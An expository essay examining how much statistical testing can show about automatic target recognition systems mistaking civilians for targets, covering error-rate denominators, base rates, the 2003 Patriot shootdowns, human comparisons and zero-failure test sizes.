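# How Far Testing Can Certify That Automatic Target Recognition Rarely Mistakes Civilians for Targets

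## Automatic target recognition and what testing is asked to show

Automatic target recognition software classifies what a sensor picks up as a kind of military target or as something else. It grew out of Second World War efforts to find enemy aircraft in radar data. Engineers later extended it to optical and infrared images taken from aircraft and satellites, for use in reconnaissance, navigation and aiming weapons, according to *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), which describes a system from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Deep learning researchers usually call the same task object detection and classification.

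Automatic target recognition software will sometimes mistake a civilian for a target. The obvious way to find out how often is to run it on many cases with known answers and count the mistakes. It is much harder to say what that count can show when the acceptable rate is very low, such as one civilian in ten thousand.

### From sensor data to a classification

The classic design for automatic target recognition came from Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its three stages in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, which covers synthetic aperture radar, a sensor that forms images by day or night and in nearly any weather. Prescreening quickly scans a large scene and discards background that plainly holds no target. Discrimination examines the remaining patches more closely and removes natural clutter. Classification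 then assigns each surviving patch to a category, sometimes down to the model of vehicle.

Modern systems mostly recognize targets with a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Engineers collect images and label each one correctly. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that they then commonly split the collection at random into one part for training and one for testing. Training adjusts the numbers until the formula's output agrees with the labels. Because nobody writes down what a tank looks like, it is hard to tell afterwards which features of an image the network responds to.

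For each new image, the network computes a score for every category, typically between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" can be read as a 90% probability only if someone has checked that about nine in ten objects with that score are tanks. To turn scores into classifications, someone has to choose a threshold, and the system reports a target whenever the score reaches it.

A recogniser can miss a real target by scoring it too low, or misidentify a civilian person or object by scoring it high enough to pass for a lawful target. Suppose engineers test one on 1,000 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

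| Threshold | Military vehicles missed, of 1,000 | Civilian vehicles misidentified, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 180 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 1 |

Raising the threshold means that fewer civilians are mistaken for targets but more real targets are missed. In this example, a threshold high enough to reduce misidentifications to one in ten thousand misses two-fifths of the real targets. The same trade-off applies to airport baggage scanners. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) reports a highest achievable detection rate for rubber of 93 per cent, with a false alarm probability of 16 to 18 per cent at that setting.

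So a low misidentification rate is not enough to show that a system works well. If the threshold is set too high for anything to meet, the system will misidentify no one, but it will also find no targets. The rate also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 raises misidentifications from 9 to 60, so a commander who does this because the system is missing too many targets can no longer rely on the figure from the original test.

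Radar engineers have long fixed the false-alarm rate first and held it constant. Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *CFARnet*, call this a standard requirement in classical methods and add that it is less well understood for machine learning. In that literature, a false alarm is any report of a target where there is none, including one caused by a rock or a patch of sea, so a published false-alarm rate does not measure how often a system mistakes civilians for targets.

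### From a classification to an operator or a weapon

The classification often appears on a screen as a marked object that an analyst can accept or reject, but it can also trigger a weapon. The international lawyer Aurel Sari compares two Israeli munitions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Harpy flies to an area chosen before launch, circles, and listens for radar emissions. It compares each emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on any radar that matches, but breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that, according to its maker, uses deep learning to learn the characteristics of a target type before the strike. In its standard use, a pilot picks the target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb, which then homes in with or without a human in the loop.

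Sari also considers a wider use of a weapon like the SPICE-250, in which it searches an area for several categories of target whose positions are unknown at launch. People would still choose the categories, approve them as lawful, and set how certain a match must be. The software would make every decision about an individual object. The misidentification rate matters most in this arrangement, because no person looks at the object after the software scores it and before the weapon strikes.

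In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, reviews how militaries currently use weapons that select their own targets. These weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them. The ICRC also says that militaries are expanding the types of target and the situations in which they use these weapons.

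### Object type and legal status

A recogniser sorts people and objects by what a sensor can measure, such as shape, heat or movement, but the legal principle of distinction is based on their status. It allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out, it also protects combatants who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight.

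For some objects, the type nearly settles whether they are lawful targets. A hostile air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, and the Harpy homes in on the emission that makes it one. A truck's type doesn't settle its status, because it may carry shells one day and flour the next. The status of people is harder still to determine, because it can depend on intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and is a lawful target while that participation lasts, but stealing the weapons to sell them is not direct participation. A person's status can also change within seconds. In another ICRC example, a soldier lays down a rifle to surrender, and the movements may look much the same in sensor data as those of a soldier about to shoulder one.

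A weapon built for such cases has to rely on proxies for the legally relevant features. Sari observes that its reliability depends on how well those proxies track the legal category. Suppose a recogniser finds rifles perfectly, and its designers have decided that anyone with a rifle counts as a fighter. In a district where one in twenty men with rifles is a herdsman guarding animals, the system will mark all of those herdsmen as targets, but a test that labels only "rifle" and "no rifle" would record no errors.

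A recognition benchmark can measure how often a system mistakes civilians for targets only if its labels record legal status. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) reports 2,409 correct answers on 2,420 test images, or 99.55 per cent. Its ten labels are vehicle types, including the T72 tank, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The labels do not record who was using each vehicle or for what purpose. The result therefore shows that the system is good at telling these vehicles apart, but provides no information about how often it would mistake civilians for targets.

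Engineers could try to label status instead, but the ICRC holds that these judgements depend on context and that nobody can reduce them to numerical values for a target profile. A panel of lawyers could still review recorded scenes and label those on which they agree. But the theft example shows a limit that better labels cannot remove. If a lawful target and a protected person can produce the same sensor data, a recogniser that has only that data must classify both the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them.

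### The claim and its terms

A trial is one occasion on which the system classifies something and somebody can check the answer. "Error rate" can mean the share of wrong answers counted in a test, or the share there would be over an unlimited run of such trials. A commander cares about the second number, which nobody can observe.

Confidence is a property of the method used to estimate the true error rate from the errors counted in a test. A 95 per cent upper confidence bound is a limit calculated from test results by a method that gives a figure below the true rate in at most 5 per cent of repeated tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from language model testing, in which no harmful output in 520 prompts yields a bound of 0.57 per cent, or roughly one in 174. Engineers also use "confidence" in an unrelated sense, for the recogniser's score on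 a single image. A track record is a system's observed performance in tests and in use, offered as the reason for relying on it.

The claim to examine is that a commander may rely on a learned recogniser whose workings nobody understands, because its tested error rate is low. The claim deserves to be taken seriously. Doctors relied on aspirin's observed effects when they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

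The roboticist Mary Cummings, once a US Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "meaningful human control" is too vague a demand, and that pilots under time pressure make too many mistakes for it to protect anyone. She says states should instead require strict certification, with rigorous tests showing that a weapon does better than humans would in similar circumstances. If a weapon passed, she thinks there would be an obligation to use it. But she concedes that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors. Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2019, but that does not improve the tests. If anything, it makes testing harder, because rarer errors are harder to count.

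*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* distinguishes two kinds of trust a commander might place in a weapon, one based on predictable performance and the other on confidence that the weapon will operate in line with ethical principles. A low error rate is mainly evidence of predictable performance, and only in settings where that rate holds.

Opponents doubt that any error rate would be enough. The ICRC compares using a weapon to firing blind if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asks for traceability and explainability as well as reliability. Hughes, a legal scholar, warns that deep learning algorithms for target recognition can appear to work as intended when they do not.

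Part of this dispute would remain even if everyone knew the error rate exactly. A defender of the claim can say that a known rate is itself a prediction, about many uses rather than one. The ICRC disagrees, at least for complex swarms, where it finds it hard to accept that a commander working from probability distributions could reasonably anticipate the effects. Hughes raises a separate concern, that the good test results may be misleading. The claim assumes that tests have shown the rate to be low, so if they haven't, it fails whatever one thinks about explanation.

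### Where one in ten thousand comes from

The figure is illustrative. The law of armed conflict states its standards in words and sets no number for how often a system may mistake a civilian for a target. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains that Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, has rules for cases of doubt about a person's or object's status and obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari collects national interpretations of these rules. British doctrine gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief in good faith. The expert manuals set no threshold.

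Many lawyers think this is right. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single required level of certainty, and Sari agrees that the certainty required varies with the military advantage at stake and the risk a mistake would pose. These standards also differ in kind from an error rate. They concern how sure an attacker must be about a particular object at the time of the decision, whereas an error rate measures how often a system is wrong across many objects and depends heavily on which objects are counted. Norway's "more likely than not", taken literally as a probability, means anything above one half.

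Existing proposals for setting risk thresholds do not give a number for civilians. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues rate each weapon on a grid of severity against likelihood. They would leave the tolerable level to deliberation among states, militaries, humanitarian organisations and others. They do not attach numbers to legal principles, because there is no consensus and any value could look arbitrary. Their grid is also too coarse to set a threshold for civilians. Its likelihood scale runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and the lowest band extends to 0.20, so a one-in-ten chance of a given harm and a one-in-ten-thousand chance receive the same likelihood rating.

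Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that no major framework for regulating AI defines "acceptable risk" numerically. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability, openly and as a value judgement, before engineers compute an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. Their model is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. Their proposal is meant for civil systems, and a rate per hour can't be converted into a rate per classification without further assumptions. But the same order of steps applies to target recognition, so someone with the authority would first have to choose the required rate, meaning the highest misidentification rate they would accept, and be accountable for it.

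One in ten thousand is a reasonable stand-in for the rate such an authority might choose. It is far looser than the aviation figure, but about 45 times stricter than the error rate in the 2018 radar benchmark, where the only mistakes were confusions between vehicle types. Even so, a system that met the required rate exactly and classified 50,000 civilians over a campaign would, on average, mistake five of them for targets.

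## What the misidentification rate is counted against

To interpret a misidentification rate of one in ten thousand, readers need to know what the ten thousand are. If a system mistakes ten civilian vehicles for targets, dividing those errors by the number of vehicles it examined gives a much lower rate than dividing them by the number of attacks that followed.

### Four denominators

Each version of the misidentification rate has the same numerator, the number of civilian objects that the system classified as targets. The rate per civilian object examined divides this number by all the civilian objects the system classified, correctly or not. The rate per target report divides it by the number of times the system reported a target, which gives the share of target reports that are wrong. The rate per engagement divides it by the number of attacks, and the rate per mission divides it by the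 number of flights or patrols.

Engineers use "false alarm rate" for rates with different denominators. In radar, *CT-CFAR* (2025) divides false detections by the number of samples that contain no target. For drone detection systems, *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024) divides false alarms by all the alarms given. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) reports false detections per unit of area for software that searches runways for unexploded bombs, while *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists rates per pixel and per frame. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found four different formulas for the term, including one that measures the share of real attacks a system misses. A buyer quoted a false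 alarm rate of 0.01 per cent should therefore ask for the formula.

Even a rate per civilian object depends on which objects are counted. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, counts only objects that might fool the recogniser, such as those similar in size and shape to a target. Leaving out the other objects can raise the rate a good deal. Suppose nine in ten civilian vehicles in a district are motorcycles, which the system never takes for tanks, and the rest are cars and trucks. If the system's rate over all civilian vehicles is one in ten thousand, its rate over cars and trucks is one in a thousand.

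Video raises a similar problem. A camera that takes 25 images a second and watches a car for ten seconds gives the recogniser 250 images to classify. Suppose it errs on one image in ten thousand, and one wrong image is enough for a target report. The chance of misidentifying a given car is then between one in ten thousand, if the errors are concentrated on as few cars as possible, and one in forty, if no car is misidentified in more than one image.

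### One recogniser, four rates

At its highest threshold, the invented recogniser described earlier misidentified 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000 and found 600 of 1,000 military ones. Suppose it flies 100 missions, examining 1,000 civilian vehicles and 5 military vehicles on each. In total, it examines 100,000 civilian vehicles and misidentifies about 10. It also examines 500 military vehicles and correctly reports about 300. So about 10 of its 310 target reports are wrong, or about one in 31.

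Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. It turns the chance of a target report, given a civilian vehicle, into the chance of a civilian vehicle, given a target report. To do this it needs the base rates, meaning the shares of civilian and military vehicles among everything the system examines. Here those are about 99.5 and 0.5 per cent:

(0.0001 × 0.995) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.995 + 0.6 × 0.005) ≈ 0.032

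To convert reports into attacks, suppose that every reported vehicle is attacked, that military vehicles travel in convoys so that one attack deals with two of them on average, and that each misidentified civilian is driving alone. The 310 reports then lead to 160 attacks. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a district with a tenth as many military vehicles.

| Errors counted against | 500 military vehicles present | 50 military vehicles present |
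|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles examined | 10 of 100,000 (0.01%) | 10 of 100,000 (0.01%) |
| Target reports | 10 of 310 (3%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Engagements | 10 of 160 (6%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Missions | 10 in 100 | 10 in 100 |

The recogniser performs equally well in both columns, and the same number of civilians are harmed. The share of attacks that hit civilians rises from 6 to 40 per cent only because there are fewer real targets.

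Guessing the base rate can therefore be very misleading. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) suggests starting from even odds that a target is present when nothing better is known. For this recogniser, even odds would imply that about one report in 6,000 is wrong, but the true proportion in the left-hand column is nearly 200 times higher.

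### How exposure multiplies a small rate

The expected number of errors is the rate per civilian object multiplied by the number of civilian objects examined. At a rate of one in ten thousand, 10,000 objects give one expected error, though the actual number may be higher or lower. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. It is under 10 per cent for 1,000 objects and about 95 per cent for 30,000.

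The expected number of mistakes holds even if the errors are not independent, but the 63 per cent figure does not. If the recogniser misidentifies only one model of delivery van, many missions will pass without a mistake, and then a mission over a delivery depot will produce several.

Jacques worked out the same relation for munitions that search an area and attack what they recognise. Multiplying the number of confusable objects per square kilometre by the chance of mistaking each one for a target gives the rate of false attacks per square kilometre, α. If the objects are scattered at random, the chance of searching an area A without a false attack is e^(−αA). In a search area of 50 square kilometres, a size Jacques uses, an error rate of one in ten thousand gives about a 10 per cent chance of a false attack if there are 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and a 0.1 per cent chance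 if there is one vehicle in every five square kilometres.

So the same munition's rate of false attacks per mission can differ by a factor of a hundred depending on where it searches. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than from a search for a command van near a highway junction. A manufacturer that quotes a single rate per mission is assuming a particular location, even if it doesn't state one.

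### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system was deployed to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. It misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members. The victims were friendly aircrew rather than civilians, but the same arithmetic applies.

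The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, put the number of coalition flights, or sorties, at about 41,000 over 30 days. The Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft therefore come to about one in 20,000 sorties, half of what a requirement of one in 10,000 would allow. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts engagements instead. American units made eleven, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes.

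The count of nine missiles is fairly reliable. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives nine interceptions from nine attempts. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* also reports nine, plus six missiles that the batteries did not engage because of where they were going to land. Fox News notes that US Central Command had earlier claimed at least ten. A count of ten would make the mistakes two of twelve, or 17 per cent.

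The number of misidentifications is less certain. According to Boese, the system also targeted a third coalition aircraft. That aircraft mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, and the Patriot never shot at the aircraft. A count of wrong classifications rather than shootdowns should probably include this case, which makes the rate about one misidentification per 14,000 sorties.

The count of 41,000 sorties is the weakest number, because not every sortie came within a battery's view and the Patriot could not misidentify aircraft it never saw. If only a tenth came within view, the rate was about one shootdown per 2,000 aircraft seen. But an aircraft could also pass several batteries and appear to each of them. The Defense Science Board says that possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Multiplying 41,000 flights by the 60 fire units deployed gives about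 2.5 million observations, or roughly one shootdown per 1.2 million, but this assumes that every unit could see every flight. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not give the number of friendly aircraft that batteries actually classified, which is needed to calculate a rate per object.

The sortie and engagement figures differ mostly because of the base rate. The board describes about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and an operating procedure that was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and the Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, about one engagement in 450 would have been wrong. The error rate per engagement would have been about 80 times lower, even though the system was no better at telling aircraft from missiles.

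The shootdowns also had causes other than misrecognition. The board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly" and that batteries were often cut off from the wider air picture. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation, an early-warning aircraft had tracked the F/A-18 and reported it as friendly, but the Patriot did not connect that report with its own track. Boese reports that Patriots had already engaged friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002. Hawley says that operational tests had revealed track misclassification, a problem that developers never fully fixed and operators' training did not cover. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Army doctrine later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode.

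### Which question each rate answers

A tester should usually measure errors per civilian object examined. Jacques treats the chance of error on an object as a property of the sensor and recogniser, and the density of objects as a property of the place. A tester can therefore estimate the chance of error without forecasting how many tanks an enemy will send. For the same reason, a required rate of one in ten thousand makes most sense per civilian object. The rate still depends on the mix of civilian objects, as the motorcycles show.

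A commander looking at a marked object on a screen, by contrast, needs to know how likely it is that this particular object is civilian, and only the rate per target report indicates this. Suppose there had been only 5 military vehicles among the 100,000 civilian ones across the 100 missions. With the same error rate of one in ten thousand civilian vehicles, the recogniser would make about 3 correct reports and 10 wrong ones. A reported vehicle would then more likely be civilian than military, so a commander with no other information could not meet even Norway's test that a target be more likely lawful than not.

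A commander deciding whether to launch needs the misidentification rate per mission. With the method in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005), the mission planner caps the chance of a false attack and then chooses the threshold that finds the most targets within that cap. In one example, a munition meets 25 false targets on average. The threshold that maximises the chance of hitting the real target gives an error rate of about 2.5 per cent per false target and a 32 per cent chance that the mission ends in a false attack. Capping that chance at 20 per cent requires roughly halving the error rate per false target, and lowers the chance of hitting the real target from 54 to 48 per cent.

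The strongest case for counting per engagement is practical. Militaries record their attacks, and an attack leaves something to investigate, whereas hardly anyone records the civilians a system correctly ignored. Counting per engagement can also reveal differences between weapons that other counts hide. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes the analyst Larry Lewis's finding that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused about as many civilian casualties per incident as manned aircraft, but were about ten times as likely to cause them per engagement. An "incident" here is an event in which civilians were harmed, so counting per incident leaves out every strike that harmed none. CNA attributes the difference to how forces selected targets for drones rather than to the aircraft themselves. However, a force can lower its per-engagement rate by attacking more lawful targets while harming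 just as many civilians.

The risk to a civilian living under the system depends on the rate per object multiplied by how often the system examines them, so none of these rates measures it alone. Someone examined once a day for a year, with a one in ten thousand chance of error each time, has about a 3.6 per cent chance of being misidentified at least once if the errors are independent. They may well not be, since a farmer whose irrigation pipes look like a rocket launcher could face most of the district's risk.

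### People as a benchmark

People misidentify civilians too, and Cummings would certify a weapon if it did better than humans in similar circumstances. Checking that requires measuring people and the machine against the same denominator, on the same kinds of object, with similar time and information. It also requires counting the targets that both miss.

The best-known military figures do not count misidentifications against the number of decisions soldiers made. CNA found that misidentification lay behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one and wounding four. Cases like this show, as CNA argues, that having a human decide does not guarantee a correct decision. But "about half" is a share of civilian casualties, so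 it does not measure how many decisions soldiers got right.

Suppose 50 of 100 civilian deaths came from 50 separate misidentifications. The soldiers' error rate would be one in 100 if they had made 5,000 decisions about civilians, but one in 100,000 if they had made five million. The share of deaths caused by misidentification can also rise without soldiers getting worse at identification. If better-aimed bombs halved the other 50 deaths, that share would rise from half to two-thirds.

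Friendly-fire statistics have the same flaw. If an army loses few soldiers to the enemy, friendly fire can account for a high share of its deaths even when it makes few mistakes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking* puts friendly fire at about 24 per cent of US battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War and 11 per cent in the 2003 invasion, though CNA's figure for 2003 is 17 per cent of casualties. The magazine reports a lower share in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, when total deaths were far higher.

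Zenko's *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes* reports 12,354 US strikes and an official count of 119 civilian deaths, or about one death per hundred strikes. This is a rate per engagement, but it does not measure how often strikes misidentified civilians as targets, because the deaths include bystanders near correctly identified targets and one strike can kill many people.

Experiments come closer to a rate per object. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, had twelve US soldiers fire live rounds at pop-up silhouettes. Each silhouette appeared for three or four seconds, 75 to 200 metres away, and only its camouflage pattern marked it as friend or enemy. With clear goggles and no identification device, the soldiers shot 20 of 60 friendly targets. With the darkest goggles and no device, they shot 41 of 60. When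 a device on the rifle identified every friend correctly, they shot none of 180. Individual soldiers differed widely. With clear goggles and no device, two shot all five of their friendly targets and four shot none.

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, put 24 volunteers at a simulated checkpoint and told them to shoot only enemies. Without a decision aid, they shot friends significantly more often than with either of two aids, and they hit fewer enemies. In earlier pilot studies, participants had worried so much about killing friends that they became overcautious, so Bryant and Smith rewrote the instructions to stress the urgency of stopping enemies. A human error rate therefore depends on the instructions people are given, much as a recogniser's rate depends on its threshold. A fair benchmark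 would be a soldier with the best available aid, since that is the realistic alternative to the machine.

Kogler's one in three and the machine's one in ten thousand do not show that the machine is thousands of times better. Kogler's soldiers had seconds to judge targets designed to be confusable, and a third of those targets were friends. A soldier who walks past a thousand people in a market without raising a rifle has made a thousand correct classifications, which experiments of this kind do not count. Per civilian seen, the human rate in ordinary operations must be much lower than one in three, but these experiments cannot show how much lower.

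CNA proposes that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong thing. That would be better than comparing shares of casualties, but it can still mislead if far more civilians are examined in one case than in the other. A recogniser that makes half as many errors per civilian examined as a soldier will misidentify fifty times as many civilians if it examines a hundred times as many.

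## What a test with no errors proves

Suppose a recogniser classifies 10,000 civilian vehicles in a test and makes no errors. Its true error rate may still be above zero. A recogniser that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 10,000 would complete such a test without an error about 37 per cent of the time, and one with twice that error rate would do so about 14 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the system meets a required rate of one in 10,000. A longer test without errors would be stronger evidence, and simple algebra gives the length needed.

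### Deriving the bound

Call the true misidentification rate p. The chance that the recogniser classifies one civilian vehicle correctly is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that an error on one vehicle makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting two right is (1 − p)², and the chance of getting all n right is (1 − p)^n. (Related trials usually prove less.)

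This chance falls as p rises. At some value of p, an error-free run of n trials has only a 5 per cent chance of happening, and at any higher rate it is less likely still. That value is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. To find how many trials bring the bound down to a required rate, set the chance to 0.05 and solve for n:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

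Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of one in ten thousand, the last line is −2.9957 ÷ −0.000100005, or 29,955.8, so the tester needs 29,956 trials.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The formula then shrinks to n ≈ 3/p or, turned round, p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

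Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

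The table gives the number of error-free trials for a range of required rates.

| Required rate | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent takes about half as many trials again, and raising it to 99.99 per cent only triples the original number. By contrast, each tenfold reduction in the required error rate takes ten times as many trials.

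Only civilian objects count towards these totals, so a test on 20,000 tanks and 10,000 civilian cars contains 10,000 trials.

Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the formula gives the minimum number of trials for every statistically valid test in which fewer errors never weaken the evidence. A cleverer analysis of the same trials therefore cannot lower that minimum. They tried to show that car detectors using laser scanners kept their share of wrong detections below set limits on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Showing that the share is below one in a thousand takes at least 2,995 trials. Their largest set of frames for choosing a detector setting held 2,849, so no setting could have qualified for that limit, even if every frame had counted as an independent trial.

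### Five intercepts in five attempts

Live weapons tests are usually far smaller. In 2017 the US Army tested a new version of Patriot, the air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The new version intercepted all five flying targets in the test, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing.

With n = 5, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent. In other words, a system that failed to intercept 45 per cent of its targets would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. One that failed an eighth of the time would get a perfect score about half the time. (The rule of three would give 60 per cent here. It is a good approximation only above about 30 trials.)

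Even 45 per cent is generous, because it treats the five engagements as repeats of the same trial. Three of the targets were short-range ballistic missiles, one was a medium-range ballistic missile and one a cruise missile. Taken separately, the three short-range intercepts give a bound of 63 per cent, and the single intercept of each other type gives a bound of 95 per cent. The battery also fired three interceptors at the medium-range missile, so that success is little evidence of a single interceptor's reliability.

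The five intercepts also don't show how often Patriot mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles, because the targets were all real missile targets. DOT&E was still recommending that the Army test the system in exercises with many different aircraft, and fly a test against a radar-homing missile, the kind of weapon Patriot had mistaken a British Tornado for. It also judged the system on more than the five intercepts, reporting that operators' training was inadequate and that, according to preliminary data, the ground equipment broke down more often than the requirement allowed.

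A recogniser is much easier to test than an interceptor, because nobody has to fire anything. Testers can feasibly run thirty thousand classifications, which would not be feasible with missile launches.

### Allowing some errors

A tester does not have to fail a system for a single mistake. If the test allows one error, the system can pass by making none or by making exactly one, and the chance of passing is

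(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The second part contains n because the single error could fall on any of the n trials. Allowing two or three errors adds similar terms. A computer can then find the number of trials, n, at which the total equals 0.05 for the required rate. For a required rate of one in ten thousand at 95 per cent confidence, the results are as follows.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed (about) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
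|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The same pattern appears at looser requirements. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers control software trained by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to show a failure rate of at most 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence: 45 if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

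In a very large test, a system can pass with an observed error rate quite close to the maximum allowed. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, imagine software that recognises stop signs and may miss at most 0.2 per cent of them. On 100,000 images of stop signs, a system at exactly that rate would miss 200 on average. They calculate that the software must miss fewer than 149 to pass at 99.99 per cent confidence, which is unusually strict. At 95 per cent, the same test would allow about 176 misses.

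A zero-failure test leaves no margin for a later error. Suppose a recogniser passes the 29,956-trial test and then misidentifies the next civilian vehicle. The upper bound on its error rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000, so it no longer meets the requirement. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, says the 95 per cent interval moves from 0 to 3/N before the error to roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N after it, where N is the number of observations. The first error rules out a rate of zero, but it is not a sign that the system is drastically worse than the tester thought.

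### How often a good system fails

A serious drawback of the zero-failure test is that it often rejects recognisers that meet the requirement, as the right-hand columns of the table show. A recogniser with half the required error rate fails 78 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the required rate still fails about a quarter of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a recogniser would need a true error rate of about one in 284,000, some 28 times better than the requirement.

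Test engineers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The 5 per cent in the derivation limits only the consumer's risk. In an example from DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, where the consumer's risk is 10 per cent, a 7,780-mile test that allows one failure rejects a good system 58 per cent of the time. Lengthening the test to 18,550 miles and allowing five failures reduces this to 32 per cent.

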